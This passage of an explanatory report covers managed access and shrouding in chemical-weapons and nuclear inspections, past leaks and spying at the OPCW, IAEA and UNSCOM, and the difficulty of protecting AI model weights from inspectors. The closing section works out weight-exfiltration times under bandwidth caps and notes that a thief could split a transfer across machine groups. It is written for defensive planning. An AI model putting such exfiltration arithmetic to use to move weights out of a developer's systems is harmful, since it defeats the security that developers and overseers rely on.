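Unlike the chemical treaty, the standard nuclear agreement does not exclude the agency's liability for leaks. Under Article 17, international law governs claims between the state and the agency over damage from inspections, except damage from nuclear accidents. Either side can take most unresolved disputes to a three-member tribunal, whose decision is binding. A state could therefore try to recover losses from a leak, but it would have to prove that the agency was responsible. The firm that owned the secret has no claim of its own under the agreement, so it would have to persuade its government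 to bring the case and pass on any compensation.

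## How do managed access and shrouding work?

Managed access limits the information inspectors get, while secrecy agreements and countersigned lists govern information they already have. The host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see, and the host must then show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. A common method is shrouding, in which the host covers equipment, displays or papers so that inspectors can be near them without learning from them.

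The fullest rules on managed access are in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. No challenge inspection had taken place anywhere by May 2004, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a bulletin for American firms, and none is known to have taken place since. The evidence on how managed access works therefore comes from practice exercises and routine inspections, which use many of the same methods.

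Suppose a state accuses an undeclared pilot plant of turning thiodiglycol into mustard gas. The plant is really developing a new ink with a secret catalyst, and its owner wants to disprove the accusation without revealing the catalyst.

### From the request to the perimeter

The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council. The request must describe the suspected violation, the information behind the suspicion, and the size and type of the site. The accusing state can withhold the exact location at first, but the inspected state must learn it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The inspection team may not include nationals of either state.

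The Council has 12 hours to stop a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping a request takes 31 votes, three-quarters of all 41 members. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), which records a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries, describes such a vote as extremely unlikely.

The inspectors bring a map with a requested perimeter, a line around the area the accusing state wants them to inspect. If the host objects, it may propose a different line that encloses the whole requested area. A wider perimeter keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, but it gives a cheating host more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's line becomes final.

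The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. Including the 12 hours' notice, the owner of the pilot plant could have five days to prepare. A declared plant gets much less time, because the inspectors must reach it within 24 hours and can normally enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

In five days, the host could cover a catalyst vessel, but it could also remove drums of mustard gas. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must therefore start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered the host's monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". The inspectors may search departing vehicles, subject to managed access, but not people or their private cars. During one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles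 left at a change of shift, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. That was a sensible way to look for bulk chemicals, but an employee could have driven away with documents or a computer drive.

### Briefing and entry

Before the team enters, the site's managers provide a scale map and explain what happens in each building. They may also point out equipment, documents or areas they consider sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. Tucker found that some of the best briefings came from chemical companies during routine inspections, and some of the worst from US military sites during exercises, where the hosts tended to reveal as little as possible. This may be a poor way to protect secrets, since inspectors who do not understand a building have more reason to ask to see inside it.

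The inspectors then write a plan listing the areas they want to enter. They have 84 hours, including nights, unless the host agrees to an extension. They should start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches. In the United States, the government must seek a criminal warrant if the owner refuses entry.

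Paragraph 48 lists some of the measures the host may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The table applies these measures to the pilot plant.

| Measure | What the plant might do | What inspectors could still check |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Lock away recipes and customer lists | Records of thiodiglycol received and used |
| Shrouding displays, stores and equipment | Cover the catalyst vessel and control panel | The vessel's size, or a part the host uncovers |
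| Logging off computers and turning off data displays | Hide temperatures and pressures | Production logs, with unrelated entries blacked out |
| Limiting what sample analysis reports | Reveal only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present | Whether the sample contains traces of mustard gas |
| Random selective access | Open only some of its laboratories | The rooms the inspectors choose |
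| Entry by individual inspectors, in exceptional cases | Admit one inspector while the others wait at the door | That inspector's observations |

If the host withholds full access to anything, it must also make "every reasonable effort" to show that the hidden object or area is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At the pilot plant, the owner could keep the catalyst vessel covered but let inspectors trace the pipes from it to the ink tanks.

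The duty requires only effort. The host decides whether to lift a shroud, and the inspectors may leave unconvinced. A refusal is also hard to interpret, because an honest firm could refuse access to protect a valuable process, and a state could refuse it to hide an illegal weapon. Tucker notes that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building containing filled munitions, since refusing to cooperate would have less serious political consequences than being caught. Workshop participants saw few if any benefits for inspectors in managed access, and expected inspectors to become suspicious if a host asked for too much of it.

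### What to cover

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, warned that a chemical plant's instrument panels could reveal the temperature and pressure of a process, and that container labels could identify suppliers. Residue on a valve might show that another product was made with the same equipment. An engineer who saw plant diagrams might also deduce how materials flow through the process.

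Staff can prevent some of these leaks cheaply by putting tape over a gauge or label, turning an object around, or moving it to another room. Larger shrouds cost more, and covering a control panel can interfere with production. The pipe layout is harder to hide, because inspectors may need to follow the pipes to understand what the plant makes.

The Office of Technology Assessment advised firms to decide exactly what needs protection before buying covers. The secret might be a machine's size, shape or existence. A cloth can hide the markings on a catalyst vessel but not the presence of the vessel itself.

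### Choosing rooms at random

Random selective access allows the host to keep most rooms closed, provided that the inspectors choose which ones to open. Suppose a building has 40 rooms, 2 of them contain evidence of a violation, and the inspectors may open 10. They miss the evidence only if both rooms are among the 30 that stay closed. The chance of this is 30/40 for one room, multiplied by 29/39 for the other. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

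1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39) ≈ 44%.

A violator would escape detection more than half the time. To have a 90% chance of finding evidence, the inspectors would have to open 27 of the 40 rooms, which would expose most of the host's secrets. The chance of detection also depends on how widely the evidence is spread. If it were in only one room, inspectors who opened 10 rooms would find it 25% of the time, but if it were in 10 rooms, they would find at least some of it about 96% of the time. The method is therefore more likely to detect a large operation than a small laboratory.

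These figures assume that the inspectors recognise the evidence when they see it, that they have no reason to prefer one room to another, and that the host cannot move the evidence once they have chosen the rooms. Tucker describes a fictional case in which inspectors could enter 5 randomly chosen rooms out of 15 in a research laboratory. Some participants thought this was probably the wrong use of the method, which works best for spaces that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers.

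Several participants would have let the team walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open before picking five rooms. In the 40-room building, if such a walk let inspectors correctly rule out 20 rooms, inspecting 10 of the others would give them a 76% chance of finding evidence, up from 44% without the walk. But the host would have to give them a glimpse of all 40 rooms.

### Sampling

Inspectors analyse samples with a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a mixture and identifies them from the masses of their fragments. A full analysis could expose trade secrets, so the OPCW uses "blinding" software to hide some of the results.

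The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) bulletin on sampling describes a program that compares sample readings with a library of known chemicals and counts a match above 80% as an identification. The final result shows only the chemical that the inspectors are looking for.

Tucker describes five levels of blinding. At the strictest, the machine shows only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, without naming it. This resembles an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer. But the chemist can't tell whether the match was exact or partial, or whether the machine is working properly. The software also misses new poisons that aren't on the treaty's lists. Workshop participants preferred to have inspectors do the analysis in front of the host, without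 blinding. This would help the host check the inspectors' work, but the inspectors would still see the full results.

Time also limits sampling. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. Samples taken less than 48 hours before the inspection ends might require an extension or an outside laboratory.

Title 22 of the U.S. Code forbids sending any sample collected in the United States under the Convention to a laboratory outside US territory for analysis. The Convention requires at least two OPCW-designated laboratories to carry out any off-site analysis. In 2006 the United States had two, an Army centre in Maryland and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, so it could satisfy both rules. The ban makes it harder for a foreign competitor to obtain a sample of the catalyst. However, the accusing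 state would have to accept an analysis by laboratories that work for the accused government. If other countries adopted the same rule, the United States would face this problem when it suspected them.

### The inspection report

The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base, and the Director-General sends it to both states and the Executive Council. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and may identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants to keep inside the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat adopts the state's proposed changes where it can, but it makes the final decision.

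The report must also assess how much access the host gave and whether it was enough for the inspectors to do their job. For the pilot plant, it might record that the owner kept one vessel covered, showed where its pipes led, and provided samples that contained no mustard gas. Detailed information about the accusation goes into an appendix that stays at the Secretariat. Other governments could therefore learn that the owner had covered a vessel without learning much about the vessel.

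### Routine inspections

Routine inspections involve less bargaining, especially if a facility agreement has already settled the terms of access. If the same site later faces a challenge inspection, inspectors have unimpeded access within the boundaries the agreement sets, and the two sides negotiate only about access beyond them.

Many ordinary plants have no such agreement. Under the rules reproduced in Acts Online's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the OPCW concludes an agreement for plants that make organic chemicals outside the treaty's lists only if the inspected state requests one. The host may instead manage access to these plants using the rules for challenge inspections.

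The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* describes a fairly predictable visit. After a briefing of up to three hours, the inspectors tour the site by vehicle. They look at delivery areas, process lines, control equipment and the outside of reaction vessels, and compare the plant's records with its declaration. The visit can last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant, such as one that makes thiodiglycol, but only 24 hours at plants making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. The host can agree to an extension.

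The handbook recommends most of the measures in paragraph 48, as well as planning routes around sensitive areas and blacking out unrelated information in records. It also suggests "hide in place", which means leaving a sensitive machine where it is and not drawing attention to it. This could work with an inspector who has no particular interest in the machine, but it is a weak defence against a spy who knows what to look for.

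American law also bars inspections from extending to pricing, research, patent, personnel and certain other data unless the Convention requires it. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at chemical weapons destruction facilities. The U.S. Code bars employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from joining, so a firm need not worry that these regulators will use the visit to look for unrelated offences.

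By February 2006, the United States had hosted 67 routine inspections, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) review of the first five years. The firms reported an average cost of about $24,000, less than half what the bureau had expected. In the first eighteen months, American officials and inspectors disagreed several times about how much access the treaty required, but they resolved these disputes through fuller orientation tours and clearer guidance on where a plant begins and ends. The bureau concluded that it had fully demonstrated compliance at every site. This is the host government's own assessment, but it suggests that inspectors and firms can get used to managed access when visits are frequent and the rules are familiar.

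Sampling had been used much less. By then, OPCW teams had taken samples at industrial sites only twice worldwide, both times at the inspected state's request.

### What the trial inspections found

Governments tested these methods while they were still negotiating the treaty. A British defence minister told Parliament that Britain had carried out six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). The aim was to find out whether a site could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security.

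John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summarised the lessons of the British trials for Tucker's workshop. With careful preparation, hosts could allow some form of access to even the most sensitive buildings. They gained credibility by being open where they had nothing to protect, but when they seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected the hosts of steering them.

One British exercise also tested the role of the observer, whom the accusing state may send. The organisers gave the observer a list of intelligence to collect. The host responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of hiding essential information. The confinement stopped the spying but damaged the inspection's credibility.

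American trials at private plants provide more direct evidence about trade secrets. The third US National Trial Inspection took place at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who was unfamiliar with the plant's operations and had orders to collect as much proprietary information as possible. By looking around and auditing records, the engineer deduced enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money.

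The Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that this may have been a worst case. The engineer had two and a half days to concentrate on spying, with no regular inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team. The trial was also a single test at one plant. Even so, the engineer used only normal inspection methods, so the result shows a skilled visitor can learn a valuable process without stealing a document or sample. Closer escorts and better-screened records might have reduced the loss, but the trial did not measure by how much.

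The same exercise tested whether soil, water and air samples could reveal what a plant was making, and how far from the building samples could be taken and still do so. The chemicals tested included an intermediate used to make the weedkiller glyphosate, according to *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*. Such samples could help inspectors detect an illegal process from outside, but they might also reveal a legal one that the owner had shrouded.

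The second US trial was more reassuring about documents. The host company installed a locked container on site for sensitive papers that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or operating procedures.

### Two nuclear parallels

Nuclear inspectors also use managed access. The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. Under Article 7, a state can request managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The state can tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need managed access.

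Article 7 also limits what the state can hide. The arrangements may not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This standard is firmer than the chemical treaty's "reasonable effort" because it concerns what the inspectors can establish. The host also has less time to prepare. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, but this can fall to two hours or less if its inspectors are already at the site for certain other checks.

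New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, used shrouding to protect the design of nuclear warheads. It limited how many warheads each country could deploy, so inspectors needed to count the warheads on a missile but did not need to see their shape. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one to check. The host then showed them the front of that missile with a soft cover over each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

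Cloth covers suited this task because inspectors could still count the warheads under them. If a chemical reactor were covered, inspectors could not tell whether it was making ink or mustard gas. The host could still have tried to pass off a warhead as other equipment. If it declared a covered object non-nuclear, the inspectors could check the claim with a radiation detector without removing the cover.

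## Have international inspectors leaked secrets?

Confidential information has leaked from the OPCW, the IAEA and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. Most of the leaks concerned wars, weapons programmes and the inspectorates' own investigations. There is no publicly documented case of an international inspector passing a company's trade secret to a competitor.

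### The Douma leaks

The best-documented leak by inspection staff came from the OPCW's inquiry into a suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The team reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. About ten weeks later, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics who doubted the official account, published an internal assessment in which an OPCW inspector questioned whether two gas cylinders found in Douma had fallen from aircraft.

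The OPCW's Director-General appointed outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic records. *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2020) gives their findings on two former employees, referred to as Inspector A and Inspector B.

Inspector A was not on the inquiry team, but he helped it in Syria and later made an inventory of its Highly Protected information on the cylinders. In July 2018 he contacted companies about an engineering study without permission, and the team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. According to the investigators, he then recruited university professors, misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them, and gave them a USB drive. He claimed the drive held only open-source material, but the investigators found documents and images on it that were Highly Protected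 at the time. He also sent the professors drafts of his assessment from a personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018, but the investigators found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information about the inquiry with staff, some of whom had no need to know it. Both men refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. WikiLeaks later published an email on 23 November 2019 and five more documents on 14 December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*.

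The leak mainly hurt the OPCW, because critics used the assessment to question its competence. The organisation censured both men, introduced compulsory confidentiality training with a yearly declaration by each employee, and began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations.

The case against Inspector B has since weakened. The former inspector, Brendan Whelan, appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at the OPCW. The judges agreed that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had initially sought, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction. The ruling concerned disciplinary procedure and did not settle whether he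 was right about Douma. The leak itself is undisputed, but nobody has proven who released the documents.

The OPCW's system of classification and restricted access did little to stop Inspector A, because he got the material through his job. Screening might not have helped either, since he had first joined in 1997 and had once been a team leader. He seems to have wanted to change the public account of Douma, and he told officials he was happy that his information was finally available. An inspector who sold a catalyst recipe, by contrast, would want the leak to go unnoticed.

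### Break-ins and surveillance

Outsiders have also targeted the inspectorates' files. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian intelligence officers who had set up specialised equipment near the OPCW's offices and were preparing to hack its networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The Netherlands expelled the officers and, that October, made the operation public. DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018) reported that Russia dismissed the accusation.

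At the time, the OPCW was examining the Douma attack and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. A Dutch general said the officers had planned to go next to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that analyses samples for the OPCW, according to The Moscow Times (2018). There is no public evidence that they took any data from the OPCW on this occasion, but the OPCW depended on its host country's intelligence service, rather than its own defences, to stop them.

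The attacks have continued. OPCW (2025) describes a high volume of phishing and malware in 2024, much of it sophisticated and aimed specifically at OPCW staff. That year the OPCW introduced a tool to control the accounts with the widest access to its systems. It was also still improving the security of its building after Kurdish demonstrators got inside in December 2021. The remaining work needed to meet the UN's minimum security standards would cost €6 million, and the OPCW had not yet secured all the funding.

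The IAEA's best-known break-in was less damaging than it first looked. In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 nuclear experts who had worked with the agency, and urged them to support an investigation of Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. The hackers took the details from an old server that the IAEA had already shut down. The agency expressed regret and said it had fixed the weakness. Its head, Yukiya Amano, said he did not believe the hackers had obtained sensitive information about inspections. The break-in mostly harmed the experts, because a hostile group had publicly linked their names to the agency.

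A more serious loss became public only in 2022, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and that Iranian officials had used them to prepare cover stories for the agency's investigators. The Journal's evidence came from an archive that Israeli agents had stolen from Tehran in 2018, and without it the loss might never have become public. In June 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had clearly established that its documents had been in Iranian hands. Neither the agency nor Iran has publicly explained how Iran got them.

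Governments have also listened in on inspectors. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the United States had intercepted dozens of phone calls between Amano's predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats. American officials were reportedly looking for material that would help them remove ElBaradei from his post. Even if that was their aim, the calls could have contained information Iran had given the agency in confidence.

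### Leaks after information reaches governments

An inspectorate has to report to its member states, and some of them break its rules. In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly quoted the Spiez laboratory's confidential report on the Salisbury samples. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* describes this as an open breach of the confidentiality rules and says Russia had obtained the report secretly.

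Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, which implied that Britain had misidentified the poison. The OPCW replied that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratory's accuracy. It had to reveal part of its checking procedure to correct a misleading leak. A firm in a similar position might have to choose between leaving a false claim unanswered and disclosing more of its secret.

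The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly leak. The IAEA sends them to member states, and news agencies usually quote them within hours, before the 35-member Board of Governors has decided whether to release them. The reports give the size of Iran's uranium stocks and the number and type of centrifuges at its plants, figures that inspectors have checked on site. Iran has repeatedly objected to the leaks, including in a formal complaint in February 2021. The leaker could be a diplomat or an IAEA employee, and the reports have so many recipients that it is hard to find out which.

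In one case the likely route of the leak is clearer. In July 2016 the Associated Press obtained a confidential document in which Iran had told the IAEA how it planned to expand uranium enrichment in later years. The AP said a diplomat had shared it. The document resembled a company's production plan more than a weapons secret. Iran had good reason to keep it private, but the IAEA could do little to protect it once other governments had it.

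Most mistakes by governments are probably more mundane. The OPCW counted 10 incidents in 2024 in which states made errors handling confidential information, down from 25 the year before, and linked the fall to training. Its account of this security work doesn't give a figure for errors by its own staff.

The closest case to a leak of commercial secrets began in December 2002, when Iraq gave UN inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its past weapons programmes, including the names of foreign suppliers. The inspectors intended to withhold those names, partly because suppliers were useful sources. The German newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* obtained the information anyway and named dozens of German and American firms. The reports hurt the firms' reputations, but they revealed who had sold equipment to Iraq, not how anyone made it. The information came from Iraq's own declaration, and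 it is unclear who passed it on.

### Espionage through the inspections in Iraq

UNSCOM is the clearest example of a national intelligence service using inspections for its own purposes. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying them. It also relied on a few governments, especially the United States, for surveillance aircraft, communications equipment and expert analysis.

Some of UNSCOM's intelligence work was deliberate. Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, so from 1996 inspectors carried radio scanners to record Iraqi security forces talking during inspections. UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekéus, had approved this. American, British and Israeli specialists helped decode the recordings, which could warn inspectors that guards were moving material out of the back of a building. The recordings helped UNSCOM do its job, but they also gave three governments access to Iraqi security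 communications.

The United States also ran an operation that UNSCOM had not approved. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post, citing American officials and documents, that intelligence agents posing as UNSCOM technicians had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system. For about three years the agents intercepted microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The intercepts were valuable to American military planners but mostly unrelated to banned weapons.

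American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM with intelligence but denied using it to undermine Iraq's government. But Ekéus said in 2002 that the United States and other Security Council members had tried to use inspections to learn about Iraq's military organisation and Saddam Hussein's movements. Ekéus had run UNSCOM for six years and had no obvious reason to help Iraq, so his statement strongly supports the main charge.

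The damage from the spying is harder to establish. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and some of their targets belonged to the security units that UNSCOM had studied. The military analyst William Arkin argued that inspection information had helped planners select those targets. American planners had other sources too, so nobody outside government can say which targets depended on information from UNSCOM.

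The inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing, and UNSCOM never returned. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection findings for it. The OPCW and the IAEA also employ their own inspectors, which makes this kind of takeover harder but would not stop a government from secretly recruiting one of them.

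### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

For more than fifteen years, Iran has accused the IAEA of leaking or spying. In June 2010, Iran barred two inspectors, alleging that they had reported falsely and disclosed information before its official release. The IAEA stood by the inspectors. After a bomb killed the nuclear scientist Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012, Iranian diplomats suggested that the killers had used information from IAEA interviews.

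The charge grew more serious in June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several scientists. Shortly before the attack, Iranian media had published documents that they said were captured from Israel and proved that Grossi had coordinated with it. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. No independent body has publicly confirmed that IAEA staff gave Israel the scientists' names or any targeting information.

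Israel would not necessarily have needed the IAEA to identify Iranian scientists. A Security Council sanctions list had publicly named two of them, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2007. Attackers wounded Abbasi-Davani in 2010 and killed Fakhrizadeh in 2020. Israel also had its own agents in Iran, as the theft of the archive showed. Discovering that an adversary has a secret therefore does little to identify who supplied it, and a company that suspected an inspector would have the same difficulty.

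Inspectors have also suspected their hosts. In 2011 the IAEA looked into reports by its inspectors that Iranian officials might have tampered with phones and laptops that the inspectors had left unattended during visits. Nobody has publicly proved that claim either.

Iran's accusations could be true even though they are convenient for Iran. Iraq called UNSCOM's inspectors spies for years while obstructing them, and the accusation turned out to be partly true.

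### The number of inspections

Known leaks are few compared with the number of inspections. The IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification visits and similar field activities each year. UNSCOM sent more than 200 missions to Iraq. The OPCW has inspected industrial sites more than 4,000 times since 1997.

| OPCW industrial inspections in 2024 | Number | Average inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|
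| Schedule 1 sites | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 sites | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 sites | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 137 | 8 |

An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day. The engineer in the Monsanto trial worked out much of a production process in two and a half days, so lack of time would probably not be a spy's main obstacle.

These were all planned inspections. The OPCW still has no record of keeping secrets after a short-notice search of an unprepared firm.

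The Confidentiality Commission, the OPCW's body for disputes over leaks, received no cases between 1997 and May 2016, according to OPCW (2016). In May 2024 its members were still practising on a mock dispute, and *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) described them as well equipped to act "if called upon". No case has become public since. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because only states can bring disputes and the Douma leaks never reached the Commission.

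The Director-General must also report every year on how the Secretariat handles confidential information. Member states considered the report for 2024 at their conference in November 2025, as OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) records.

The OPCW's handling of one country's name suggests that it takes its formal duties seriously. Eight countries have declared chemical weapons, and one of them asked the OPCW to treat its name as Highly Protected. The OPCW still calls it "a State Party" in its annual report, although journalists and researchers have identified it as South Korea for years.

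### Good protection or undetected theft?

The absence of a known commercial leak could mean that the safeguards work. Hosts cover equipment, keep documents on site and decide much of what inspectors see. Chemical companies have continued to cooperate, and they might have stopped if they believed inspectors were stealing their secrets. The OPCW also published an embarrassing account of the Douma breaches, so it does not hide every failure.

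But thefts could also have gone unnoticed. The Douma documents became public because someone wanted them to be seen. The listening operation in Iraq came out after about three years, when insiders talked to reporters, and Iran's possession of IAEA documents stayed hidden for well over a decade. A company that bought a stolen process would have good reason to keep quiet. The victim might never suspect an inspector, or might keep its suspicions private to avoid alarming investors.

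A rough calculation shows how much depends on detection. Let p be the share of inspections in which someone steals a trade secret, and d the share of those thefts that become public. The chance of hearing about no thefts in n inspections is then approximately

e^(−npd).

For 4,000 inspections, this chance falls to 5% when npd reaches 3. Higher theft rates would therefore be hard to reconcile with the lack of known cases.

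| Thefts that become public | Highest plausible theft rate | Thefts in 4,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,300 inspections | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 130 inspections | 30 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 27 inspections | 150 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true number could be zero in every row. They also treat all plants alike, whereas a thief would choose the few with something worth taking. Even so, the chemical record is compatible with anything from excellent protection to infrequent but continuing theft. If an AI inspectorate made 100 visits a year and suffered thefts at the middle rate of 0.75%, it would have a 53% chance of at least one theft each year.

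The rate of leaks might well be higher for AI, because the reward would be greater. Many chemical plants that the OPCW visits make ordinary products by methods that competitors already know, so a bribe could cost more than the secret was worth. Training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a government might want the weights for military reasons regardless of price. Inspectors have made thousands of visits to chemical plants without incident, but they didn't face that kind of incentive there.

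Major powers' intelligence services tried to exploit or break into UNSCOM and, during the Salisbury and Douma inquiries, the OPCW. For a government deciding whether to let foreign inspectors near its most advanced models, those few cases are probably a better guide than the thousands of routine inspections.

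## Why are model weights harder to protect than chemical process secrets?

Stealing from an AI developer would usually be more profitable than stealing from a chemical plant, and in some ways easier. A chemical process secret is knowledge about how to run a plant, so a thief needs a plant to profit from it. Model weights are a finished product in a computer file. The table compares the thiodiglycol plant's secret catalyst with a large model's weights and with an algorithmic secret, such as a better training method.

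| | Catalyst | Model weights | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief must copy | A recipe and some operating conditions | Hundreds of gigabytes | Sometimes one sentence |
| What else the thief needs | A plant, raw materials and process engineers | A server with AI chips | Many chips, data and a research team |
| How fast it can leave | As fast as a person can walk out | Minutes to weeks | As fast as a person can walk out |
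| Signs of theft | A rival's product, perhaps years later | A large data transfer | Almost none |
| Useful life | Often decades | Perhaps a year | Until rivals find it or something better |

The weights are much bulkier than the recipe, which gives an AI firm one form of protection that chemical firms never had.

### Moving 200 gigabytes

Suppose a model has 400 billion weights, also known as parameters, and the developer stores each one in 4 bits to save memory. The file then takes up

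400 × 10⁹ × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹² bits = 200 GB.

A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices have, could carry 200 gigabytes of weights in about 27 minutes. If the host capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 18 days. Security staff would have much longer to notice it, and a thief interrupted halfway would have only part of a model, which would probably not work. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

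The next table applies the same sum to other secrets, assuming 50 MB of training code and an idea that fits into 300 characters.

| Secret | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits each | 800 GB | 1 hour 47 minutes | 74 days |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Training code | 50 MB | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| One idea | 300 bytes | 2 microseconds | 2 milliseconds |

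A cap therefore protects weights but does almost nothing for code or ideas. An inspector could also simply remember the idea.

Even for weights, a cap is hard to apply to a model that is serving customers. One megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for 1,000 users to receive 20 words a second each. A million simultaneous users would need 1 gigabit per second, and at that rate a thief who could disguise the weights as replies would again need only 27 minutes. The developer could cap each group of machines separately, but a thief with access to 100 groups could take a different piece from each and finish in less than five hours, so someone has to monitor the total as well as each connection.

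A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a storage device. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 200 GB. An AI site would need a rule like the OPCW's on clothes and belongings, but covering anything that stores data.

### Using a stolen copy

The Monsanto engineer who spied during the American trial inspection learned enough to save a competitor time and money, but the competitor would still have had to design equipment, buy raw materials and train operators. Someone who steals model weights avoids the equivalent work because the developer has already done it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, says stolen weights can be reused, trained further or offered to customers "at negligible marginal cost". Free software for running large models is widely available, although a thief might need some skill to adapt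 it to an unfamiliar design.

The thief does need chips to run the model, which seriously limits some uses. Three chips with 80 GB of memory each could hold the 200 GB model, so a single server could run it for a small group. Serving millions of people would take thousands of chips, which are scarce and subject to export controls. A chip shortage would therefore hold back a company trying to take the developer's customers, but it would hardly hinder a criminal group seeking help breaking into computers.

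The theft of model weights can be harder to detect than the theft of a chemical process. A competitor using a stolen catalyst has to sell a product, and the catalyst's owner has some chance of noticing the theft because a laboratory can analyse that product for traces of the process. A government could run stolen weights inside its own buildings without selling anything. If a thief offered the model to the public, its owner might recognise it from its replies, but by then other people might have copies too. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The same would happen if a thief posted stolen weights online.

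### How quickly weights age

Weights lose commercial value much faster than most chemical processes. A plant can use the same catalyst for decades, whereas AI developers replace their best models several times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, a Chinese developer that stole the best American weights would gain at most about a year.

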